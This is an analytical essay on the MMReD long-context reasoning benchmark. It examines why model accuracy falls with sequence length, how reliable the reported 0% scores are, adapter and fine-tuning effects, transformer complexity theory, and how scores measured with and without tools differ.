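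Training on practice questions is probably a bigger worry than memorized answers. A developer who has the generator, or writes a similar one, can produce any number of practice questions with correct answers. New test items don't protect against this, because they come from the same templates and follow the same rules as the practice questions.

Developers already train on other kinds of synthetic long-context tasks. *LoongRL* (2026), also from ICLR, describes how to turn short questions that require several facts into difficult long-context ones by adding chains of random identifiers. The researchers trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each sampled answer against others to the same question. These models rivalled o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on long-context reasoning. Training on artificial tasks can evidently teach something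 useful, so not all of it is cheating.

Kurkin and colleagues found that on MMReD, neither GRPO nor supervised fine-tuning generalized well to longer sequences, which gives the benchmark some protection against developers who train models only on short ones. But a developer could generate 128-step sequences and train on those directly. If the model then scored well, its score would not distinguish a general ability to keep track of many states from a narrow routine for characters and rooms.

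Testers could check whether a model has learned more than the task format by changing the setting and keeping the logic. They might replace the people and rooms with parcels and warehouses, reword the questions, or use more steps than the model saw in training. Such variants are easy to produce because the generator controls difficulty. If accuracy dropped sharply on them, the original score would have reflected practice on the format more than an ability to reason over a long sequence.

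## How accuracy falls with length, in text and in images

In their ICLR abstract, Kurkin and colleagues give only one exact score for the decline in accuracy, the 0% that leading reasoning models got on certain tasks at 128 observations. They don't name those models or tasks, or give settings that would help readers interpret the score, such as the number of questions and the limit on how much a model could write before answering.

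The earlier Lomonosov summary has more detail about the pattern but no exact scores. Kurkin and colleagues chart the performance of model families at different lengths, using colours from green for good to red for poor. They report that most models lost accuracy beyond 32 frames, that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat standard ones, and that models used frames in the middle of a sequence about as well as those at the ends. These findings concern models from early 2025 or before. The ICLR abstract doesn't mention them, and the final experiments may have produced different results.

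The abstract's phrase "consistent performance drop" could describe a model's accuracy falling from 98% to 90% or from 70% to 5%.

### How short 32 observations is

A text observation takes roughly 100 tokens, so 32 observations take about 3,200. That is about 2,400 words, or 2.5% of a 128,000-token window.

The same 32 observations, as images of 2,000 tokens each, would take 64,000 tokens, or half of that window. The summary's statement about "most models" doesn't separate text from images, so it doesn't show whether the number of observations or the number of tokens mattered more. If text and image models began to fail at the same number of observations, despite a twentyfold difference in tokens, the number of observations would be the better explanation. If text models could handle many more observations before failing, the cause might be the token count or the difficulty of reading the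 images.

The figure of 32 is probably also approximate. In MERA's version of the benchmark, the next length after 32 is 64. If the original tests used the same steps, a model that succeeded with 32 observations and failed with 64 could have started to fail anywhere in between.

Kurkin and colleagues report that VideoLLaMA3, an LVLM designed for video, did better than other models, apparently by coping with longer sequences, but still struggled with more than 64 frames. At one frame per second, 64 frames cover about a minute of video. This isn't a direct estimate of how much video the model can follow, because real video is much more repetitive.

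### Reasoning models and code models

Kurkin and colleagues infer from DeepSeek-R1's lead that better reasoning mechanisms might help more than larger models. R1 is a poor test of that idea because it is also very large, with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), although it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. A cleaner comparison would be with DeepSeek-V3, a standard model that DeepSeek built from the same base. Showing that reasoning matters more than size would require a small reasoning model to outscore a much larger standard one.

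Testers can give a standard model some of the same advantage by instructing it to work through the observations step by step before it answers. If the standard models in the summary had to answer straight away, R1's lead may come partly from the chance to write things down rather than from its special training.

The abstract lists models specialised for code among those whose accuracy declined. They are a sensible group to include, since tracing a program by hand means following variables through a loop, which is similar to following characters from step to step. Practice on programs evidently didn't prevent the drop. It may have made the drop smaller, but the abstract has no separate figure for these models.

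### Facts in the middle of the input

Models can be worse at using information from the middle of a long input than from its beginning or end. Researchers called this "lost in the middle" in 2023, when they moved a relevant document to different places in a prompt and found that models answered best if it came first or last. (The Lomonosov summary cites a different work for the effect, a paper on recurrent memory, which looks like a slip in the reference list.)

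To check for positional bias, Kurkin and colleagues plotted accuracy on the scene-referenced tasks, where the answer depends on specific frames, against the position of those frames. They found no significant drop in the middle and concluded that the decline with length comes from "genuine long-context challenges rather than positional biases".

If the test was large enough, the result rules out an easy explanation for the retrieval tasks. If testers asked 50 questions about middle frames and 50 about frames at the ends, and accuracy was around 80%, chance alone would often produce differences of 8 points, so a real gap would have to be about 16 points to stand out. With 500 questions in each group, 5 points would be enough. Averaging over models could also hide an effect, because one model's higher accuracy on early frames can cancel out another's higher accuracy on late ones.

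The conclusion is less secure for the whole-sequence tasks. These tasks have no single frame whose position testers can vary, and a model might still underweight the middle of the sequence when counting steps. MMReD's generator would make this easy to test. The answer to "Where did Boris spend the most steps?" stays the same if testers reorder the steps, so they could put most of Boris's time in the study at the ends of one sequence and in the middle of another. If accuracy differed between the two, position would matter for these tasks.

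Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench* provides a little evidence on how position affects newer models. It reports scores as of August 2026 on a test in which a model finds a value in a long input and checks a claim against it. When the value was near the beginning, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 91.2%, against 92% on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85.3%, against 88.1%. The classic effect would predict better scores at the beginning, but neither model did better than its average there.

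### Text compared with images

MMReD's paired versions allow a direct comparison of one model's accuracy on text and on images. Neither the abstract nor the summary reports the gap between the two, but the abstract does report that accuracy fell in both LLMs and LVLMs. Other tests give a rough idea of how much difficulty images add.

MM-NIAH is a needle-in-a-haystack test with long documents that mix text and pictures. It asks models to find hidden items, count them or reason about them. Wizwand's *Long-context Multi-modal Understanding on MM-NIAH 128K*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists these scores from May 2026:

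| Model | Retrieval | Counting | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMProLong | 57.8 | 8.7 | 60.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 52.3 | 7.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 48.8 | 19.7 | 33.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 29.8 | 1.8 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.3 | 16.3 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.5 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

Counting was the weak point, as one would expect from MMReD's design. Four of the six models were far better at finding items than at counting them. The reasoning scores are more surprising, because MMProLong did slightly better on reasoning than on retrieval, and two other models did nearly as well on one as on the other.

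The comparison has limits. MM-NIAH scatters its items among filler, so even its counting tasks are sparse. Counts are also harder to guess. At least five of the six models have only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may well count better.

In *ReadBench*, accuracy fell mainly on inputs of several pages, whatever the resolution, so blurred letters were probably not the main cause. The models could apparently read a single page well enough but had trouble using many pages together. Similarly, an LVLM might understand each of MMReD's pictures on its own but do badly when given 128 of them.

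That inference is tentative, because pages of print and pictures of rooms test different skills. A model can be trained on many scanned documents but on very few tasks that require working out which figure is in which room.

Images can also make an input shorter. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) study vision-text compression, which packs long text densely into images. Systems such as DeepSeek-OCR and Glyph use it to cut the number of tokens by a factor of 3 to 20. At those rates, a 12,800-token MMReD sequence would take between 640 and about 4,270 tokens as pages of text rendered as images, compared with 256,000 when each observation is a separate picture.

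A third version of MMReD, with the text observations printed on page images, would therefore be useful. It would contain the same words as the text version, so a lower score would suggest that the model had trouble reading the pages or handling the dense format. If a model did well on the printed pages but badly on the pictures of rooms, the cause would probably be the drawings themselves or the much longer input.

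For a benchmark about combining observations, the number of observations is a more natural horizontal axis for a chart than the number of tokens, provided readers know how many tokens each observation takes. By the combined token count that Wang and colleagues use in MMLongBench, 128 text observations are about as long as six images of 2,000 tokens each. A chart with tokens on the horizontal axis would put those two inputs at about the same point, although the text has over 20 times as many states to keep track of.

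### How pictures reach the language model

Kurkin and colleagues report in the Lomonosov summary that accuracy also depended on the adapter, which connects an LVLM's image encoder to its language model. Models with QFormer-based adapters and cross-attention did better on whole-sequence tasks than models with simple MLP adapters.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small, basic network. As an adapter, it converts each patch's vector separately into the form that the language model uses, so a picture with 576 patches becomes 576 tokens.

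A QFormer is a small transformer with a fixed number of learned queries. Each query uses attention to gather information from the whole picture and produces one vector. BLIP-2, which introduced the design in 2023, used 32 queries, so every picture became 32 tokens, however detailed it was.

With cross-attention, the pictures' vectors stay outside the text sequence, and extra layers in the language model let each text token collect information from them. The pictures therefore take up little or no space in the sequence, but the model still has to find the right information among all their vectors.

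A sequence of 128 pictures takes 73,728 tokens at 576 tokens per picture, but only 4,096 at 32 per picture. A QFormer may therefore help simply because it makes the input 18 times shorter.

The summary's result is hard to attribute to the adapter, because models with different adapters usually differ in many other ways. They may differ in language model, size and training data, including how much of that data has several images in one prompt. Any of these could affect a counting task more than the adapter does. The summary also omits the number of models in each group and the size of the difference. If only one or two models used a QFormer, a single good one could account for the whole result.

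Developers could settle the question by training the same language model on the same data with each type of adapter. They should also test an MLP adapter followed by pooling, which merges the vectors of neighbouring patches until each picture takes only 32 tokens. If that version matched the QFormer's accuracy, the number of tokens would be the likely cause. Kurkin and colleagues credit VideoLLaMA3's better results to "advanced pooling techniques", which hints at an answer, but its developers also trained it on video, which exposed it to ordered frames.

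The finding may not hold for other material either. A picture of a few people in a few rooms holds little information, so 32 vectors are probably enough for it, but the same rate of compression could lose many of the hundreds of words in a scanned contract. A developer who chose an adapter based on MMReD might end up with a model that reads small print badly, even though it counts well.

### The 0% scores at 128 observations

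A model that scores 0% may still have a true accuracy above zero, and the fewer the questions, the higher that accuracy could be. If it gets all *n* questions wrong, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true accuracy is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or 5.8% for 50 questions.

In the earlier example of two characters who move at random, a model that always guessed the most likely number of steps they spend together would be right about 7% of the time at 128 steps.

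| Questions, all answered wrongly | Highest true accuracy still plausible | Chance that a 7% guesser gets them all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 23% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.07% |
| 500 | 0.6% | Practically zero |

A 0% score on 20 questions would hardly distinguish a model from this guesser, but a 0% score on 100 would almost certainly mean the model was doing worse. The guesser has an advantage because it calculates the most likely total from how the characters move. A model that picked a number from 0 to 128 at random would be right less than 1% of the time and would miss 50 questions in a row about two-thirds of the time.

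When the answer to a question is a room, a model that guesses at random will almost certainly score above zero. The chance of guessing wrongly 50 times in a row is about one in 640 million with three rooms and about one in 9,000 with six. The zeros are therefore more likely to come from questions whose answers are large counts or, if MMReD includes them, long lists in which every item has to be right.

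Even on counting tasks, a model that roughly kept track should sometimes be exactly right by luck. If its errors were typically around 3 steps in either direction, it would get the correct total about 13% of the time, and the chance of getting all 50 questions wrong would be less than one in a thousand. If they were typically around 10 steps, it would still be right about 4% of the time. A score of zero therefore suggests large errors or a consistent bias, such as always missing a few visits. Testers could tell which by calculating the average distance between the correct answers and the model answers they already have.

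With 24 tasks, some scores of 0% can also occur by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 3% on every task and each task had 50 questions, it would score 0% on about five tasks. Those tasks would be no harder than the ones with scores of 2% or 6%.

So far this assumes that the models finished their answers, but testers usually limit the length of the output. A simple tally might take 25 tokens per observation, or 3,200 for the longest sequence (128 observations), which would fit within most limits. Comparing every pair of characters at every step might take 100 tokens per observation. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, a model using this method would finish at 64 observations, which need 6,400 tokens, but not at 128, which need 12,800. Its accuracy could fall from high to zero between those two lengths without any loss of ability.

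If the zeros occurred because the model never produced the required answer format, scores would be close to zero at every length, including 32. Kurkin and colleagues report the zeros specifically at the maximum length, which is some evidence against this explanation. It doesn't rule out a formatting problem, because after thousands of tokens of reasoning a model may stop following formatting instructions that it followed on shorter inputs.

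Reasoning models also sometimes answer before they have used all the relevant information. On MMReD, a model might carefully tally the first 70 observations and then confidently give a total. A larger output limit wouldn't prevent this, though it would help a model that had run out of space.

The models' written output could help explain the 0% figure. A tally that breaks off partway would suggest that the model hit the limit, while a correct total in the wrong form would point to a scoring problem. A complete tally with mistakes would suggest that the reasoning failed. Until someone reports how often each occurred, the 0% figure is firm evidence that the models failed those tasks as the researchers ran them, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have done them under other settings.

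### MERA's Russian version

The AI Alliance's leaderboard for reasoning in Russian is open to newer models. Its shortest MMReD sequences have 32 states. According to the Lomonosov summary, most models failed beyond that length, so the Russian version leaves out the shorter sequences on which early models did well. This may be deliberate, since the creators of two of the other three problem sets on the leaderboard removed problems that were too easy to separate strong models.

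Neither the July announcement nor the September announcement of MERA Text 2.0 includes an MMReD score. The ICLR results are too old to show how well the leading models of December 2026 would do, because models may have improved a lot on MMReD, as they have on many other tests.

Users of the July leaderboard would need a score for each length as well as an overall MMReD score. A model that scored 90%, 60% and 30% at the three lengths would have the same average as one that scored 60% at all of them, but only the first would show the decline the benchmark was built to measure. Scores in Russian aren't directly comparable with the paper's unless the tasks, prompts and output limits are the same.

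MMReD isn't one of the 12 tests in MERA Text 2.0 (AI Alliance, 2026). Its three reasoning tests cover words with opposite meanings, types of logical reasoning, and ambiguous references in sentences. A high ranking on MERA Text 2.0 therefore doesn't show that a model can keep track of 128 states.

MERA Text 2.0 combines the scores within each category using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes a root. One weak result therefore pulls the combined score down sharply. Scores of 80, 80 and 10 have an ordinary average of 57 and a geometric mean of 40. If the 10 became a 0, the average would fall only to 53, but the geometric mean would be 0. If MMReD's 24 tasks were combined this way, a single 0% would make a model's combined score 0, regardless of its results on the other 23.

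### What newer models do on related tests

VELC-Bench includes several models from 2026, and as of August not all of them could reliably check one fact in a long input. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the ten models tested, with 92%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 88.1% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 80%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came last with 58.8%.

Those scores overstate how well the models check claims, because a model only has to confirm or reject each one and can be right by guessing. If half of the claims were true, guessing would give 50%. A model that correctly checked 84% of the claims and guessed the rest would then score 92%, and one that checked about 18% would score 58.8%. Dilmegani describes the test as one of precise value matching, so it resembles MMReD's retrieval tasks and includes nothing like the tasks that require totals. A model could do very well on it and still be unable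 to count over a whole sequence.

Two other tests are closer to MMReD's whole-sequence tasks. Oolong gives a model many short texts and asks about the whole collection, such as which category of text is the most common. The model has to categorize every text and then add up the results. A second, more realistic part of Oolong uses transcripts of role-playing games.

GraphWalks, which OpenAI released in April 2025, fills the prompt with a long list of connections between points in a network. The points have random strings for names, so a model can't rely on prior knowledge. Depending on the question, the model must list either the points a certain number of steps from a starting point or the points with a connection leading to a given one. A partly correct list earns partial credit, which MMReD doesn't give.

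Counting is harder in Oolong than in MMReD because the model has to judge each item before counting it, whereas MMReD's text observations state every location outright. A model that got Oolong's totals right would therefore probably cope with similar counts in MMReD. GraphWalks mainly tests following links from one point to the next, and most of the connections can be irrelevant to a particular question. A high score there would suggest that a model could answer questions such as where Boris was when Anna first entered the garden, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could add up 128 observations.

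## Whether the failures show a limit of current architectures

In the ICLR abstract, Kurkin and colleagues reach their conclusion about architecture in three steps:

1. Every model they tested lost accuracy as the number of observations grew.
2. Two common kinds of further training, SFT and GRPO, didn't generalize well to longer inputs.
3. Current architectures therefore have an inherent limitation, and reasoning well over dense contexts will take new approaches.

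An architecture fixes things like the number of layers and how information passes between tokens, while training sets the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. Strictly, an architectural limit means that no choice of weights would let the network do the task. The term can also be used more loosely to mean that suitable weights exist but ordinary training rarely finds them. Showing a strict limit requires a mathematical proof, while showing a looser one requires experiments that change the architecture and keep the training the same.

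Kurkin and colleagues use the word "architecture" broadly and don't specify what they mean by it. Their list of tested models includes "architectures specializing in code and reasoning", but such models usually share their architecture with general-purpose ones and differ in training. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, for example, share a design, so any gap between their MMReD scores would have to come from training.

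### How a constant error rate produces a decline

The table below shows accuracy for other values of *p*, using the formula *p*ⁿ from the earlier illustration of how small errors add up. It again assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them makes the answer wrong.

| Chance of handling one observation correctly (*p*) | 32 observations | 64 observations | 128 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
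| 99.9% | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| 99% | 72% | 53% | 28% |
| 97% | 38% | 14% | 2% |
| 95% | 19% | 4% | 0.1% |

A model that handled 19 out of 20 observations correctly would get about one answer in 700 right at 128 observations. It would probably score 0% on a test of 100 questions, even though its error rate per observation is the same as at shorter lengths.

People are also more likely to make a mistake somewhere when copying out 128 entries by hand than when copying 32, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the longer list exceeds a limit of the human brain.

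Researchers could check whether the error rate per observation is constant. If it is, accuracy at 64 observations should be the square of accuracy at 32, and accuracy at 128 should be the square of accuracy at 64. A model that scored 72% at 32 observations should score about 52% and 27% at the two longer lengths. If it scored 30% and 2% instead, its accuracy per observation would have fallen from 99.0% to 98.1% and then to 97.0%, tripling its error rate. That would be evidence that length itself makes the model less accurate, but the cause might be that it saw few long, dense inputs in training, not a limit of its architecture.

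Rechecking would also help identify the cause. If a model with a *p* of 0.99 read each observation three times and took the majority result, its error rate per observation would drop from 1% to about 0.03%, and its accuracy at 128 observations would rise from 28% to 96%. This works only if the errors are random, because repetition won't help if the model misreads the same observation in the same way every time.

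If the architecture were the limit, accuracy would probably collapse at a similar length in models of different sizes, and stay low even after extensive training on sequences of that length. The most informative test would change only the architecture, because the tested models probably share much else. Most large models learn by predicting the next token in similar collections of text, and a weakness in that training could affect all of them.

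### What the fine-tuning results can show

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), researchers collect questions with correct outputs and adjust the weights to make those outputs more probable. For an output with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(*y*ₜ | question, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

The loss is large when the model gives the correct tokens a low probability. If the output is just "42", the model learns the total but gets no guidance on how to reach it, whereas a full tally also gives it feedback on every intermediate count.

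Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't need worked solutions. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-than-average answers more probable. Each answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO raises the probabilities of the tokens in the correct answers, lowers those of the tokens in the wrong answers, and limits how much one update can change them. *Exploring Fine-Tuning for In-Context Retrieval and Efficient KV-Caching in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) argues that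 SFT confines a model to particular training paths, while GRPO lets it explore different strategies for finding relevant information.

But GRPO teaches a model little on very hard tasks. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. With a true accuracy of 2%, at least one of the eight answers is right on only about 15% of questions, and with a true accuracy of 0.1%, on fewer than 1%. A model that scores close to 0% at 128 observations would learn very little from GRPO at that length, whatever its architecture.

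Kurkin and colleagues report their own experiments in one sentence of the abstract, without giving the base model, training lengths or scores. The wording suggests they trained models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. If they used the two-step and eight-step training files in the anonymous "mmred" dataset, the longest test sequences would be 16 times as long as the longest training sequences.

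Such training could even hurt performance on counting tasks. Nobody can spend more than eight steps in the kitchen in an eight-step sequence, so a model might learn to answer with small numbers, which would often be wrong at 128 steps. A network with a suitable architecture could learn this habit too if it were trained on the same data.

Researchers often fine-tune small models to save computing power, but if a model with 7 billion parameters fails, a much larger one might still succeed. A poor result could also come from too few training examples, or from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples without worked steps.

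Other groups have had more success with longer inputs. *LoongRL* describes GRPO training on inputs of 16,000 tokens, starting with a warm-up and later concentrating on hard examples. The 7B model scored 76.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, eight times the training length, against 69.4 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *LoongRL* also reports that the models' responses grew from about 200 tokens to 1,400 during training. Much of RULER is retrieval, so the same training might not work on a dense context, but the gains from GRPO did carry over to much longer inputs without a new architecture.

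*LongRLVR* gives a reason why reinforcement learning can fail on long inputs. It proves that when only the final answer earns a reward, the learning signal for finding the right evidence nearly vanishes. It adds a reward for selecting the correct parts of the context, which raised a 14B model's score on RULER's question-answering tasks from 73.17 to 88.90. Researchers could try a similar reward on MMReD, since the benchmark's generator stores every location and can compute the correct tally after each step.

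*Who Gets Cited Most?* (2025) gives Kurkin and colleagues some support. It introduces SciTrek, a benchmark whose questions about collections of scientific articles require filtering, sorting and other database-style operations on the articles' metadata. Models did poorly even after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the relevant facts in SciTrek are sparse, and it tests models whose context windows exceed 128,000 tokens, ten times the estimated length of MMReD's longest text sequences. The models may have had as much trouble finding the facts as combining them.

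Training models on 128-step sequences would be a more direct test. If models of several sizes still failed despite ample data and worked examples, the case against the architecture would be much stronger. If they succeeded, that would show the architecture can do the task.

### What theory proves about counting

Theorists have proved real limits on transformers, but these limits don't seem to cover the kind of question that MMReD asks.

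*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines what a transformer with a fixed number of layers could do with the best possible weights. If the transformer answers without first writing out intermediate steps, it applies the same number of layers however long the input is. It can do many operations in parallel, but it can't carry out a chain of operations that grows with the input when each step needs the result of the previous one.

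The theory is stated in terms of circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose gates check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. NC¹ circuits have simpler gates, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Transformers that answer straight away can solve only problems in TC⁰. Simulating a finite-state machine, which changes from state to state as it reads its input, is in general among the hardest problems in NC¹. These transformers therefore can't do this for inputs of every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class.

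Writing out intermediate steps changes this, because every written token adds another run of the network. For an input of *n* tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal find that the number of steps matters:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory |
| In proportion to *n* | More than before, including the simulation of any finite-state machine |
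| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For a 12,800-token input, log *n* is about 14 tokens. The estimated 3,200-token tally for MMReD's longest sequence is much closer to a length proportional to *n*. Reasoning models routinely write that much, so the limits on models that answer immediately are a poor explanation for the reasoning models' 0% scores.

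In principle, a transformer can count without the written steps. Suppose the question is how many steps Boris spent in the study. One attention operation could give equal weight to all 128 observations, collecting a 1 from each observation that puts Boris in the study and a 0 from the others. If he was there for 80 steps, the result is 80/128, or 0.625, and later layers only have to convert that to 80. This method requires spreading attention thinly over every observation, which looked like a handicap earlier. Merrill and Sabharwal note that many transformer algorithms use counts of this kind.

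To count the steps that Anna and Boris spent together, earlier layers would first compare their rooms at every step. Neither question requires a longer chain of operations as the sequence grows, because MMReD records everyone's location at each step.

A different puzzle would be hard in the theorists' sense. Suppose five characters start in five rooms, each observation records only that two of them swapped places, and the model has to work out where everyone ended up. The order of the swaps matters, and for sequences of any length this problem is among the hardest in NC¹. A real model might still handle 128 swaps. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, and finish in seven rounds, which might well fit into its layers. The theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, so they don't set a maximum length for any particular network.

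They also rest on several assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the network's internal numbers grow slowly with input length, whereas real models use fixed formats. This should make little difference at MMReD's lengths, since even bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent every whole number up to 256.

The positive results for long written reasoning assume an idealized form of attention that splits its weight equally among some tokens and ignores the rest. They also rely on slight changes to which tokens attention can access and how the network rescales its numbers. The upper limits don't depend on these changes.

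Related work supports both the limit on fixed-depth transformers and the benefit of written steps, under somewhat different assumptions. *Let Me Think!* (2025) cites a proof that TC⁰ circuits can closely approximate fixed-depth transformers with softmax attention, the form that most real models use. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Li and colleagues that written steps let networks with finite precision and a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems. Without those steps, the number of layers needed would be proportional to the problem's size.

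Most complexity theorists expect that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but the conjecture appears to remain open as of December 2026. If someone refuted it, the argument that transformers can't simulate every finite-state machine without written steps would fail. The method for counting Boris's steps doesn't depend on the conjecture, so it would still work.

The strict claim about architecture looks wrong for questions like these, at least for text. With images, an adapter might discard details before the language model receives them, but losing the same amount of detail from every picture would also lower accuracy on short sequences.

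The looser claim is harder to dismiss, because a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of the theory, describes relating such results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge. An architecture that can count exactly could still be a bad choice if models built on it almost never learn to do so reliably.

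### Whether memory and resets help

Written reasoning makes the context longer, which can reduce accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave models several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. The problems came from the American competition that ruAIME is based on. All five open-weights models tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate when they had to solve other problems first.

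Golikov and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier reasoning, which takes attention away from the current problem. They call it a fundamental limitation of "dense attention", the standard form of attention. (The term has nothing to do with dense contexts.)

The conclusion of Golikov and colleagues has a similar weakness to that of Kurkin and colleagues. Closed models held up better, although Golikov's team tested them only on single problems and on sequences of four. Developers of closed models rarely publish the full designs, so it is unclear whether the more resilient models use standard attention. If they do, training can overcome much of the problem. Otherwise, their design may explain the better results. Golikov's team also counted answers that reached the limit of 128,000 tokens as failures, so some of the drop may come from that limit.

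The finding is still relevant to reasoning models on MMReD because their notes grow with the sequence. But the earlier reasoning in the mathematics test was useless for the last problem, whereas counting depends on earlier results.

As a remedy, Golikov and colleagues propose resets, in which a model summarizes its progress and discards the rest of its notes. This would suit many of MMReD's questions. To find out where Boris spent the most steps, for example, a model only needs to keep one running total per room.

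Testing models with context resets could also help explain the decline. Testers could split 128 observations into four blocks of 32, have a model count each block in a fresh context, and add up the results with a program. If the model's chance *p* of handling each observation correctly is constant, splitting gains nothing, because (*p*³²)⁴ equals *p*¹²⁸. A model that counted a block correctly 72% of the time would then get all four right about 27% of the time, the same as if it had read the sequence undivided. But if the same model scored only 2% on the undivided sequence, the improvement to 27% would show that the longer context caused much of the decline.

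A recurrent memory transformer reads a text one segment at a time and passes a small set of memory vectors from each segment to the next, so the number of sequential steps grows with the input, as it does when a model writes out its reasoning. Small recurrent models did well on BABILong, which is some evidence that architecture matters. But these models were trained on the benchmark's own tasks, so a fair comparison would give an ordinary transformer of the same size the same training.

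BABILong also places less demand on a model's memory than MMReD does. Its simpler questions require the model to remember only a few facts, while a counting task in MMReD may require it to update its memory at almost every step.

Whether the question came before or after the observations would matter a lot. A recurrent model that read a question about Boris first could keep just a few totals, but one that read it last would need to have stored nearly the whole record, since the question might have been about Anna at step 5. An ordinary transformer keeps vectors for every observation and can go back to them, which is an advantage of the design that Kurkin and colleagues criticize.

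Some systems add memory through software. In *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model is trained with reinforcement learning to read a text in segments and update its memory as it goes. *Recursive Language Models* keeps the input outside the model's context, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to inspect parts of the input and can call itself on them. On MMReD, the model might give each block of 32 observations to a separate call and then add up the counts.

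If such a system did well on MMReD using an ordinary transformer, that would show that the architecture doesn't prevent the system as a whole from doing the task. A single pass over a long input might still be unreliable, but developers could work around that with a better workflow instead of waiting for a new architecture.

### What a score without tools measures

Once the locations are in two Python lists, one line of code counts the steps that Anna and Boris spent together:

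`sum(a == b for a, b in zip(anna, boris))`

A program works as well for 128,000 steps as for 128. When the observations are text, it can probably do the reading too. If every sentence follows a template such as "Anna is in the garden", a simple search pattern can pick out the names and rooms, and the model only has to write the code.

Images remain difficult for models even with tools. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 tasks about scientific images and let them run code and use image inspection tools. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 103 of the tasks (64%) right in all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only 60%, against 59%. Scientific images are presumably much harder to read than MMReD's pictures of a few characters in a few rooms, so a model with tools should do better on MMReD, although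 code can't correct a location that the model misread.

The AI Alliance measures tool use elsewhere on its leaderboard. The abilities it lists for the Luzitania problems include using external tools only when they help, while for MMReD it specifies calculations without them. An MMReD score obtained without tools measures how well a model can combine many pieces of information using only its own layers and written notes.

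A bank that wants to add up 128 transactions should let the model use a spreadsheet and test whether it copies the figures correctly, rather than test whether it can add them without tools. The same applies to server logs, stock lists and most other records that already have a fixed format.

The score is more relevant when the material doesn't fit easily into a table. Suppose a company has 128 customer complaints and wants to know whether their tone changed over the year. A program can count the angry complaints only after a model has identified them, and the model has to apply the same standard to all 128.

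It also matters when nobody has asked for a count. A doctor might ask for a summary of 128 daily notes on a patient whose weight has been falling so slowly that no single note mentions the loss. A model with tools could plot the weights in seconds, but it would first need a reason to plot them.
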